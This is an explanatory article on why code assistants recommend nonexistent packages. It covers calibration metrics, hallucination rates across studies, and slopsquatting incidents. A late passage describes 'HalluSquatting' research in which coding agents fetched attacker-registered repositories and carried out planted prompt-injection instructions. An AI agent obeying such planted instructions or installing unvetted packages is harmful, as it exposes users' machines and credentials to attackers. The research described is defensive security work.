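# Training code assistants to be calibrated about whether recommended packages exist

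## Packages, registries and calibrated confidence

Code assistants use large language models to write software on request. Much of that software relies on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers install by name. Sometimes an assistant recommends a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails with an error and the developer loses a minute. But if somebody else has registered the invented name and published malware under it, the same command installs the malware. One proposed response is to train assistants to give a calibrated probability that each recommended package exists, meaning that the probabilities match how often the packages really do exist. The obvious alternative is to look up every name, so the case for calibration depends largely on what a lookup misses.

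### From a prompt to running code

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a Python script that sorts customer emails into categories. The answer contains the script and an instruction to run `pip install scikit-learn` first. Pip is a package manager, a tool that fetches, installs and updates packages. It fetches them from a registry, which ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes as a central service that hosts published packages and lets developers search for and download them. Python's main registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index. JavaScript's is npm, which is also the name of its package manager.

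The developer or a coding agent runs the command. pip finds the name on PyPI, then downloads the package and any others it needs. This can be a lot of code written by people the developer doesn't know. In ENISA's example, installing the popular JavaScript web framework express brings in 68 packages.

Some of that code may run before the developer has used any of it. According to pip's *Secure installs*, installing packages involves running arbitrary code from them by default. This happens when a package arrives as source code and has to be built on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions. Many packages also come as prebuilt archives that pip only unpacks, and an option restricts pip to these. That option doesn't stop a package's code from running after installation. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that code in a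 package runs whenever a script imports it, and that a package can also leave behind files that Python executes every time it starts, even if nothing imports the package. In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm, a real package, used such a start-up file to send cloud credentials to an attacker's server.

npm has recently become stricter. For years it ran the install scripts of a project's dependencies automatically. Since version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, it runs them only if the developer has allowed them. Older warnings that `npm install` always executes package code are therefore out of date for anyone who has upgraded, although the code in a package still runs once the developer's program loads it.

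### Who can register a name

On both PyPI and npm, a free name generally goes to whoever takes it first. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. PyPI's *Name Retention* policy invites every user to upload content at their own risk. On npm, a publisher needs an account with two-factor authentication or an equivalent access token. npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages* includes an optional "review" step, which the package's own maintainer carries out.

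The registries have some defences. PyPI blocks certain names in advance for security reasons and has recently added automatic checks on file formats and disposable email addresses. npm blocks names that imitate popular packages and scans packages for malicious behaviour, according to its *Threats and Mitigations*. These defences do not include a person reading the code before the public can install it, and much of the protection comes afterwards. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 92% of them within 24 hours, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, but a package may be available for some time before anyone reports it. A registry listing shows only that someone uploaded something under that name; the contents may still be malicious. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) made this point early on against simply comparing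 a model's suggestions with a list of known packages.

### Package names and module names

The script in the example would contain `import sklearn`, not `import scikit-learn`. The package name is what the developer installs, and the module name is what the code imports. py-edu-fr's *Introduction*, a French teaching resource, uses this pair to explain the difference. Other mismatches are just as common. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What's the difference between a distribution package and an import package?* lists Pillow, imported as `PIL`, and opencv-python, imported as `cv2`.

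Most packages use the same name for installation and import, but only by convention. PyPI does not require the two names to be related. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* therefore warns that a developer who sees an import statement and blindly installs a package of that name may get an unintended or even malicious one.

The distinction also matters for counting errors. A program that searches PyPI for the module name can wrongly count a correct import as an invented package. Churilov had to correct for this after an earlier version of the study listed 127 names as invented by all five models, when 26 of them were correct imports of real packages.

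### How a model arrives at a wrong name

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole name is the product of these steps:

P(name | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The model's probabilities come from patterns in its training text. After `pip install scikit-`, the continuation `learn` is very likely because the full name appears in many tutorials. For an obscure task, there may be no common package name to reproduce, but the model still generates one, perhaps by joining a familiar prefix to a word for the task. The result looks right because developers name real packages in much the same way. The name isn't checked against a list of existing packages unless the assistant's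 makers have added a lookup.

Churilov suggests two more specific causes, neither of them tested. Tutorials often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and models may pick up the habit. Models may also stretch a naming convention too far. The JavaScript framework Ember ships modules with names such as `@ember/service` inside its main package, and all five models in the study treated names of this kind as separate packages to install. (Ember's own organisation controls that prefix, so no outsider can register them.)

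A model's token probabilities measure how likely it is to write a package name in a given context, which has little to do with whether PyPI lists that package. Suppose a model assigns 70% to `learn` and 30% to `image` after `scikit-`. Both scikit-learn and scikit-image are real, and the 30% reflects how likely the model is to write the second name here.

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that did not exist in the relevant registry when the model named it. It still counts as a hallucination if someone registers the name a week later. Slopsquatting is the registration of hallucinated names so that people or agents who follow the model install the attacker's code. Willison (2025) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, the organisation behind PyPI. The word plays on typosquatting, an older attack in which the attacker registers a misspelling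 of a popular package's name and waits for someone to mistype. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private one, so that the company's tools may fetch the public package instead.

### What calibration means

Suppose the assistant attaches a percentage to each package it recommends. Its confidence is calibrated if, for every value c that it uses,

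P(exists | stated confidence c) = c.

When a code assistant is calibrated, 80% of the package names it marks as 80% likely to exist do exist, and so do 60% of those it marks as 60% likely. Calibration can only be judged over many recommendations. A single package either exists or doesn't, so one recommendation at 80% can't show whether the assistant is calibrated.

The example below illustrates two common measures. Its ten names include seven real packages and three invented ones, which appear only as letters. The confidences are made up.

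| Package name | On PyPI? | Stated confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| numpy | yes | 90% | 0.01 |
| scikit-learn | yes | 90% | 0.01 |
| Pillow | yes | 90% | 0.01 |
| attrs | yes | 90% | 0.01 |
| invented name A | no | 90% | 0.81 |
| opencv-python | yes | 60% | 0.16 |
| python-dateutil | yes | 60% | 0.16 |
| beautifulsoup4 | yes | 60% | 0.16 |
| invented name B | no | 60% | 0.36 |
| invented name C | no | 60% | 0.36 |

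The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and the truth, where the truth y is 1 for a name that exists and 0 for one that does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The last column adds up to 2.05, so the score for these ten names is 0.205. A perfect score is zero, and a model that answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Invented name A accounts for about 40% of the total, because the penalty grows with the square of the error.

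Expected calibration error looks only at the gap between confidence and frequency. It sorts the names into groups (bins) of similar confidence, finds the gap in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each group b by the number of names nᵦ in it:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |average confidence in b − share of names in b that exist|

In the 90% group, four of the five names exist, so the gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. In the 60% group, three of the five exist, so the gap is zero. Each group holds half the names, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. With only ten names, this result is mostly noise. Real evaluations need hundreds or thousands of names, and the result can change with the choice of bins.

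### Why calibration is not enough

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a developer find invented packages. If 95% of the package names a model produces exist, which is close to what Churilov measured for 2026 models, and the model reports "95% sure" for every name, then the formula above holds exactly. Out of 1,000 names, 950 are real, but the confidence scores don't distinguish them from the 50 invented ones. A rule to double-check every name below a certain confidence would flag either none of them (at 90%, for example) or all 1,000 (at 97%).

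What is missing is discrimination, the ability to give real names higher confidence than invented ones. A usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen real name gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen invented one, with ties counting half. Researchers call it AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Here are three ways of assigning confidence to the same ten names:

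| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as in the first table | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% for every name | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% for the seven real names, 5% for the three invented ones | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |

By expected calibration error alone, the useless middle row wins, and the other two are tied even though one of them separates real from invented names almost without error. The Brier score notices the difference because it responds to both qualities. If names with the same stated confidence form a group, the score splits exactly into three parts:

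Brier score = calibration term − separation term + p(1 − p)

The calibration term is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and the share of its names that exist. The separation term (statisticians call it "resolution") measures how far those shares lie from the overall share p. For the first table, the sum is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. The last term, 0.210, depends only on p, so changing the confidences does not affect it.

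That makes Brier scores hard to compare across sets of names. The 95% model in the example above scores 0.0475, far better than anything but the bottom row of the table, because so few of its names are invented. The same caution applies to published results. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that works outside the model and gives each suspicious import a probability of being invented or attacker-registered. Its expected calibration error on the imports it flagged was 0.016 when it relied on PyPI lookups alone, and 0.029 when it also used information such as a package's age. The Brier score over the whole collection was about 0.022 in both cases, but a detector that assigned 2.25% to every item would also score 0.022 on a collection where 2.25% of the items were invented.

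Discrimination is probably harder to obtain than calibration. A model that gives 99% to every real name and 97% to every invented one is badly calibrated, and a developer who reads "97% sure" will install the package. But the model still ranks every real name above every invented one, so an engineer can rescale its numbers using a sample of names whose status is known. If the model gives every name 95%, rescaling can't separate the real names from the invented ones.

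Developers of code assistants have three main remedies for invented package names. They can look up every name in the registry before anyone installs the package. They can train the model to produce fewer invented names. Or they can train it to report its uncertainty, for instance by rewarding it with a score, such as the Brier score, that is best on average when the model states its true probability that a package exists.

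## How often models name packages that do not exist

Published rates of invented package names range from well under 1% to 63%, depending on the model, the programming language and what the researchers counted. Most studies report the share of package mentions that are invented, while others report the share of responses that contain at least one invented package. If a single response recommends ten packages and one does not exist, the first method gives a rate of 10% and the second gives 100%. A response that mentions no package doesn't affect the first rate but lowers the second.

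### The baseline from 2023–24 models

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They tested 16 models: three commercial GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. All of them came out before 2025, so the results are dated, but later researchers still compare newer models with them.

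Half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The researchers took the 20 most upvoted questions under each of 240 topic tags, once for 2023 and once for all earlier years. For the other half, they collected the descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and on npm for the same two periods, and had a Llama 2 model turn each description into a coding request. This gave about 19,200 prompts per language. Fourteen models answered the prompts in both languages, and two models specialized for Python answered only the Python ones, for a total of 30 runs and 576,000 code samples.

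Import statements contain module names, so the researchers needed other ways to find out which packages a model had in mind. They used three:

- They collected every `pip install` and `npm install` command that appeared in the output.
- They gave each code sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed.
- They showed the model the original prompt again and asked which packages would be useful for the task.

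Install commands were rare (less than 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's Python package mentions), so nearly all the evidence comes from models that had just been asked for a list of packages. The researchers compared each name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024. They regard their rates as lower bounds because an invented name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

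The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 of those cases (19.7%) the package did not exist. These cases included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from one company, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate in both languages, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26.12% and 35.71%.

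Models that named a wider range of packages also had higher rates of naming nonexistent ones. The GPT models named a smaller set of well-known packages, and they wrote the most correct code on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark. An earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, four to six times what Spracklen and colleagues found for the same models. The choice of prompts probably explains much of this gap.

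### Randomness and recent topics

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. Spracklen and colleagues varied the temperature of four models and found that higher settings led to more invented package names. For the OpenAI models, the rate of invented names rose only slightly between 0 and 1, the range in which most assistants run, and sharply above 1. At the maximum setting of 2, the rate reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed higher settings, and at the top of their range they named more invented packages than real ones.

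The researchers tested whether three common sampling filters, which bar unlikely tokens, would reduce invented names. The hallucination rate instead rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. For many invented names, then, the model rates the wrong tokens as the most probable. This is consistent with their finding that models often repeat the same invented name when they receive the same prompt again.

All 16 models invented Python packages more often when the prompts drew on questions and packages that had become popular in 2023 than when they drew on older ones, by about 10% on average. The researchers attributed this at least partly to training data that ends before the newest packages appear. That can't be the whole explanation, because Churilov gave the same prompts to five models from 2025–26, which were trained late enough to cover the 2023 packages, and all five still did worse on the 2023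 topics. On Stack Overflow questions, invented packages made up 3.10% of package mentions for the 2023 topics and 2.28% for the older ones. Perhaps there are still fewer tutorials and examples for packages that became popular later.

### What the invented names look like

Most of the 76,489 invented Python package names that Spracklen and colleagues studied were new combinations rather than misspellings of real names. They measured this by edit distance, the number of single characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Only 13.4% of the names were within two edits of a real package, while 37.9% were three to five edits away and 48.6% were six or more. A spelling checker would therefore miss most of them.

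Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm, while eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. A developer who copies such a name into `pip install` will not get the JavaScript package, and anyone may be able to register the name on PyPI.

The researchers had also expected many of the invented names to belong to packages that no longer existed, because a model trained on old web pages would have learned their names. They found 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but were gone by January 2024. These accounted for only 133 of the invented names, or 0.17%, so outdated knowledge of this kind was a negligible cause.

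Of the invented names, 81% were each generated by only one of the 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same family and presumably shared training data.

### Rust, model size and coding ability

Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, tested eleven models from 2024 in Python, JavaScript and Rust. They collected 455 responses from each model in each language, took the package names from the import statements, and counted the responses that included an invented package. The rates ranged from 0.22% (one response) to 46.15%. The averages were about 15% for JavaScript, 23% for Python and 25% for Rust.

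Larger models generally invented fewer packages, as did models with higher scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. Krishna and colleagues suggest using that score as a rough guide to a model's hallucination rate when nobody has measured it. More training may explain both better coding and fewer invented names, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other. The researchers also found few models that combined a top coding score with a low hallucination rate for that score. They take this as a sign that developers had not been optimising coding models for security.

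### Five models of 2025–26

Churilov repeated the baseline study in April 2026 with five newer models from four companies. He gave each model the original prompts and collected one response per prompt, 199,840 in total. The first three versions of his paper reported rates of 4.62–6.10% and a list of 127 shared names, which still circulate. Churilov then rechecked the names against the live registries and replaced both the rates and the list in version 4, from November 2026.

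In version 4, between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions are invented, depending on the model, and between 2.15% and 3.39% of responses contain an invented package. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate per mention and GPT-5.4-mini the highest. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per response, but mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. When it did answer, about 3.1% of its responses contain an invented package, which is in the middle of the group.

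The models' rates did not follow their size. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 by both measures, and Churilov has no explanation for this. The two models made largely different mistakes, so Haiku's errors are not just a subset of Sonnet's.

All five models invented 104 of the 2,282 different names that Churilov found, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42%. Over half of them are a single edit away from a registered package, whereas only 13.4% of the names in the baseline were within two edits. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because names that all five models invented are a special group and the newer registry lists contain far more Python names to be close to. Still, the most widely shared mistakes seem to be near misses, while names that only one model invented are probably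 less often close to a real package.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The table shows the share, by language, of package mentions that named a nonexistent package. It covers all the commercial models and two of the open models in the baseline, plus Churilov's five models.

| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.76% | 8.65% |
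| GPT-4 | Spracklen and colleagues | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B (open) | Spracklen and colleagues | 16.53% | 17.12% |
| CodeLlama 7B (open) | Spracklen and colleagues | 26.12% | 35.71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | Churilov | 5.51% | 2.93% |
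| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The clearest change is that a leading open model no longer does much worse than the commercial ones. DeepSeek V3.2's overall rate of 4.80% falls between those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, and the differences among the three are not statistically significant. Churilov tested only one open model, so the result doesn't extend to open models in general.

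Commercial models seem not to have improved overall. Churilov points out that his best result, 3.63%, is practically the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. The older figure covers only Python, but GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python and JavaScript together was still close, at 3.76%. The changes differed by language. All five newer models did better than GPT-4 Turbo in JavaScript, but worse than both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 in Python.

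In the baseline, models invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3% on average) than in Python (15.8%). The models Churilov tested did so more often in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points of package mentions. The gap is wider when counted per response, with each model inventing packages in 3.9–5.9% of its Python responses but only 0.6–1.1% of its JavaScript ones. Churilov suggests, but has not tested, that this is because npm's naming habits are simpler. Python developers mix hyphens, underscores and dots, and often give a package and its module different names, which would give a model more ways to assemble a plausible name.

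Some of the reversal may come from how the researchers collected package names. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models for lists of packages. Krishna and colleagues also used import statements, and they already found Python worse than JavaScript in 2024 models. Import statements can make Python look worse than it is, since Churilov's correction for module names covers only about 1,157 common ones.

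On the other hand, all three GPT models also did worse in JavaScript on the baseline's install commands, which are the part of its data most like Churilov's. Two of the three JavaScript rates are based on fewer than 1,000 commands each. The reversal is probably partly real, but its size is uncertain.

The two studies also found opposite effects for the source of the prompts. In the baseline, Stack Overflow questions produced more invented names than machine-written requests for 15 of the 16 models in Python and for all 14 in JavaScript. In Churilov's study, the machine-written requests produced more for all five models. He suspects that such requests differ from what models saw in training. Another possible explanation is that one of the instructions in the baseline study required the model to begin its reply with a package name, even though many Stack Overflow questions need no package.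 A model that has to name a package when no suitable one exists is more likely to invent one.

This difference affects any comparison between the two years. Spracklen and colleagues drew almost four package mentions from each code sample, and Churilov about 0.7 from each response. The first study measures how often models get package names wrong when a developer asks which packages to use, and the second when a developer asks for code. It is reasonable to conclude that leading models still get a few per cent of their package names wrong, but a difference of one percentage point between the studies means very little.

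Churilov offers three possible reasons for the narrower range among his models: leading open models have caught up, data cleaning may have reached its limits, and companies now use similar methods after initial training. There is no evidence yet for any of these. His rates could also understate how often models invent packages on new tasks, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and may be in the newer models' training data.

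Churilov appears to have made the latest broad measurement of leading models on ordinary requests. It covers no models released after March 2026, and the laboratories have released stronger ones since.

### Smaller models and planted names

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight open models small enough to run on a developer's own computer. The models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), recommended packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Mistral 7B named nonexistent packages least often, in 16.1% of its package mentions, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B did so most often, in 47.9%. The Qwen model's rate in Rust was 63.1%.

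Six of the eight models date from 2024 or earlier. The other two are versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, with rates of 38.2% for the smaller and 18.4% for the larger. So at least one family from 2025 still had rates like those of the open models in the baseline. The researchers did not count modules that come with the language, such as Python's `math`, as invented packages. If they had, the average for Python would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7%.

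In each of the three model families tested in two sizes, the larger model named nonexistent packages at a rate 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Lowering the temperature helped less consistently. Always selecting the most likely token reduced the average rate from 29.7% to 25.6%, but raised it in all four languages for the smallest DeepSeek model.

The rate also varied by programming language. In the pooled mentions from all eight models, 24.7% of Python packages did not exist, compared with 28.4% for JavaScript, 38.2% for Ruby and 43.6% for Rust. Whether Python or JavaScript had the lower rate depended on the model. Evidence from these two languages alone may therefore understate the problem for developers using less common ones.

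All of these rates come from prompts that don't name an invented package. Developers sometimes include one, perhaps because they misremember a name or copied it from another assistant. Djire and colleagues measured rates up to 45 points higher when they planted such names in the prompt.

Even the largest models tested in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of requests that no correct code can satisfy, fabricated an answer on 85% of the prompts about nonexistent npm and Rust packages. On requests that are impossible in theory, the fabrication rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. Larger models can apparently recognise an impossible algorithm more easily than a plausible package name that is missing from a registry. These percentages describe responses to a false premise, so they don't measure how often a model would invent a package on its own.

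### Agents that can search

Churilov's models had no access to the web or to a registry. Many coding agents have this access, and they can also run an install command and see it fail. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, Park gave eleven models 100 web-development tasks. Park made the tasks hard by combining at least four specialised areas in each and asking for the latest Python libraries. Most responses contained no invented package, but some contained two to four. Park then took the ten tasks with the most invented packages and ran them by hand on three coding agents. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, which had extra tools for searching the web and looking up current documentation, invented even fewer, sometimes by carrying a name over from JavaScript to Python.

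The halving is weaker evidence than it seems. Park picked the ten tasks on which the plain models had done worst, and some of those results would have been due to chance, so almost any system would look better on a second run. Park also took names from import statements, and one of the report's examples of an invented name is a module that a real, widely used package provides.

How often an agent invents names may depend more on whether it searches than on whether it has a search tool. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) reports that, in tests on GitHub repositories rather than packages, the agent Cursor CLI gave the correct repository 93.4% of the time when it searched and invented one 99.1% of the time when it didn't. The rate of invention without searching is likely to be far lower for packages, because their names are probably easier to remember than those of new repositories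 and their owners.

Agents may also have fewer chances to invent a package than the test prompts suggest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agent-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to an existing project, added a new library. The share was 2.8% in Python and 6.1% in C#. An agent that starts a project from nothing, however, has to choose many more packages. Pull requests also contain only the agent's final choices. If the agent tried to install an invented package and then dropped it, the name would not appear there, but any malware registered under it could already have run.

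## What attackers have done with invented names

Most of the people known to have registered invented package names are security researchers, and their packages did no damage. Criminals have also published malware under names that may have come from a model. But there is no public evidence that any of these cases involved all three steps: a model inventing a name, an attacker registering it, and somebody installing the malware because a model recommended it.

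### Lanyado's experiments, 2023–24

Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, gave the first demonstration. For *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (2023), he asked ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, popular programming questions. It recommended at least one unpublished package in response to more than 40 of 201 JavaScript questions and more than 80 of 227 Python questions. Lanyado registered one of the names on npm, with a harmless package that reported the computer's name back to him. To show that the attack worked, he played the victim himself. He asked a similar question, got the same name and installed the package.

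Other people soon registered invented names as a warning. In *ChatGPT Code Honeypot*, bermannoah credits Lanyado's post with inspiring a harmless package that tells users they should have checked the name. Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, lists an npm package that only displays a similar message.

Lanyado repeated the study on a larger scale at another company, Lasso Security, and published the results in March 2024 as *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Four models were asked 47,803 questions covering five programming languages. Invented packages appeared in 22–24% of responses from the two GPT models, 29.1% from Cohere's model and 64.5% from Gemini. These rates are much higher than those of Spracklen and colleagues partly because they are percentages of responses rather than of package mentions.

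An attacker can only use a name that the model will produce again for somebody else. Lanyado took 20 questions that had led to invented names and asked each one 100 times. He reports repetition rates of 13.6% to 24.2%, depending on the model. Some invented names are useless to an attacker even if they recur, such as the many .NET names that began with a prefix the registry reserves for a company such as Microsoft.

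Models repeatedly invented the Python package name huggingface-cli. Lanyado registered it on PyPI in December 2023 with an empty package. He also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to see how many downloads came from automatic scanners. He reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. On GitHub, he found the install command in the instructions for an Alibaba research project, which The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) identifies as GraphTranslator. The Register put the downloads at more than 15,000 over the same three months, and nobody seems to have explained the difference.

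Even the lower figure doesn't show that 15,000 developers followed a model's advice. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a tool called huggingface-cli, but it belongs to a package with a different name, so a person could easily guess the wrong install command without a model's help. A single automated build can also download the same package many times. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that the cause of the downloads is unclear. The experiment does show that a wrong name can get into a large company's instructions and bring in thousands of downloads. If the package had contained malware, the harm could have been serious.

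Lanyado called the technique "AI package hallucination", but the name that stuck was Seth Larson's, "slopsquatting". It was in use by 8 April 2025, when Gooding described the threat for Socket in *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (2025). Four days later, Willison quoted a definition by the software developer Andrew Nesbitt, who called it "the AI brother of typosquatting".

### Invented names in instructions for agents

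An invented name can also spread without an attacker. In October 2025, a developer added 47 model-written skill files to a public GitHub repository. Skill files are instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of these files included instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name blends those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

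Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name while searching GitHub for commands that call unpublished packages. He registered it on npm with an empty package on 14 January 2026. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that 237 repositories referred to the name by then.

The number counts repositories that contain the name, not installations. All 237 repeat one mistake from the same source. About 100 are direct copies of the original repository, one user pasted the file into more than 30 of their own, and none is a major project. Some later accounts get this wrong, including *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), which says that 237 repositories automatically downloaded the package within weeks.

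react-codeshift had few downloads, and nobody was harmed. It had about 74 on the first day, which is normal for a new npm package because mirrors and security scanners fetch everything. Such downloads usually stop after that, but the package had between one and four on each of the next five days. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skill files. He is probably right, although the evidence is only 12 downloads, and npm's counts don't show who or what made them.

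A later experiment gives much better evidence that agents install packages nobody has vetted. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt that describes the site for AI agents. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,265 of these files, 120 of which pointed to packages or web domains that no one had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names with packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed, from other large companies and from startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

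But models may not have invented those names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed packages and copying mistakes among the possible causes. People do make such mistakes. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of an established JavaScript project and finding that the package he was supposed to run did not exist.

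### Do invented names get registered?

If attackers look out for invented names, a public list of them should attract registrations. Churilov published such a list by mistake. On 29 April 2026 he sent PyPI's security team and Socket the names that all five of his models had invented, so that they could act before he published anything. The next day he put the same list in a public repository, where it stayed until 7 November. Somebody else's copy is still online. He had also printed some of the names in early versions of his paper.

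Churilov wrote his analysis plan before looking up any of the names. He mainly compared the published names with unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented, because these are the most similar to the published names. He matched the two groups by name length and by how often the models had produced each name.

| Names compared | Registered by 7 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published, all | 1 of 104 (1.0%) |
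| Unpublished, all | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |
| Published, in the matched comparison | 0 of 87 |
| Unpublished, in the matched comparison | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |

Publication had no visible effect, but the study could have missed a large one. With groups of this size, it had an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to about 10.5%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller increase. The matched comparison's 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but that limit depends on just two registrations among the unpublished names. When Churilov compared the published names with all the unpublished ones, the interval went up to 4.2 points. The results are therefore consistent with publication raising the rate from about 1% to about 5%.

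There are also reasons to expect a weak effect in this case. Few people may have noticed the list, since an archived copy had only 20 downloads. Outsiders also could not have registered many of the names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the more than 100 disclosed PyPI names open to registration.

Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered. One of the resulting packages, on npm, contained malware, and npm has removed it. This is perhaps the best-documented link between an invented name and a malicious package, because Churilov has the models' answers from before the registration. It isn't known whether the attacker chose the name because models produce it, or whether anyone installed the package.

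Of the other 24 registrations, one is an empty package whose publisher says it reserves the name. Another, under the only published name in the group, contains no code. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22, so the number of malicious packages could be from one to 23. Some may belong to defenders. Participants in *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a thread on a Python forum, discuss registering invented names to protect newcomers.

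Other registered names may belong to ordinary developers. Invented names sound like real ones, so somebody with a new project might well pick one. Churilov had no comparison group of equally plausible names that models do not produce, so the 1% rate is not evidence that a name is more likely to be registered because a model invented it.

### From packages to repositories

Agents download code repositories and skills as well as packages. In July 2026 Spira and colleagues described "HalluSquatting", in which an attacker registers repository or skill addresses that models invent. A GitHub address consists of the owner's name and the project's name. Users often give an assistant only the project's name, so the model has to supply the owner's name.

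Spira and colleagues asked six models for the command to download popular projects. The models gave a wrong address in 92.4% of answers about ten projects from 2025, and in 0.9% of answers about five projects from 2013–18. They had probably seen the older addresses many times in training but had never seen most of the recent ones. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the address contained an owner's name that anyone could register.

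The danger also differs from that of a malicious package because an attacker can put written instructions in the repository. An agent that reads them may carry them out with whatever access it has to the user's computer. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

To test the whole attack, Spira and colleagues registered the owner name that models most often invented for one popular project. They asked six coding assistants (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot Chat and Cline) to download the real project. In 20 trials per configuration, the assistants fetched the researchers' repository 35% to 100% of the time and carried out the planted instructions 20% to 65% of the time. Three general-purpose assistants (OpenClaw, NanoClaw and ZeroClaw) did worse when the researchers asked them to install skills. In ten trials per configuration, the attack succeeded 40% to 100%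 of the time.

These rates are for a favourable target, because the coding test used a single recent project for which several models tended to invent the same owner. The samples are also small, and four successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 42%. The results don't carry over to packages, where leading models get only a few per cent of the names wrong, but they suggest that the risk is much greater for anything that appeared after a model's training data ends. The researchers carried out the attacks themselves, kept the harmful-looking files online only briefly and warned the affected companies before publishing. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described a similar risk for invented web domains.

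### Malicious packages

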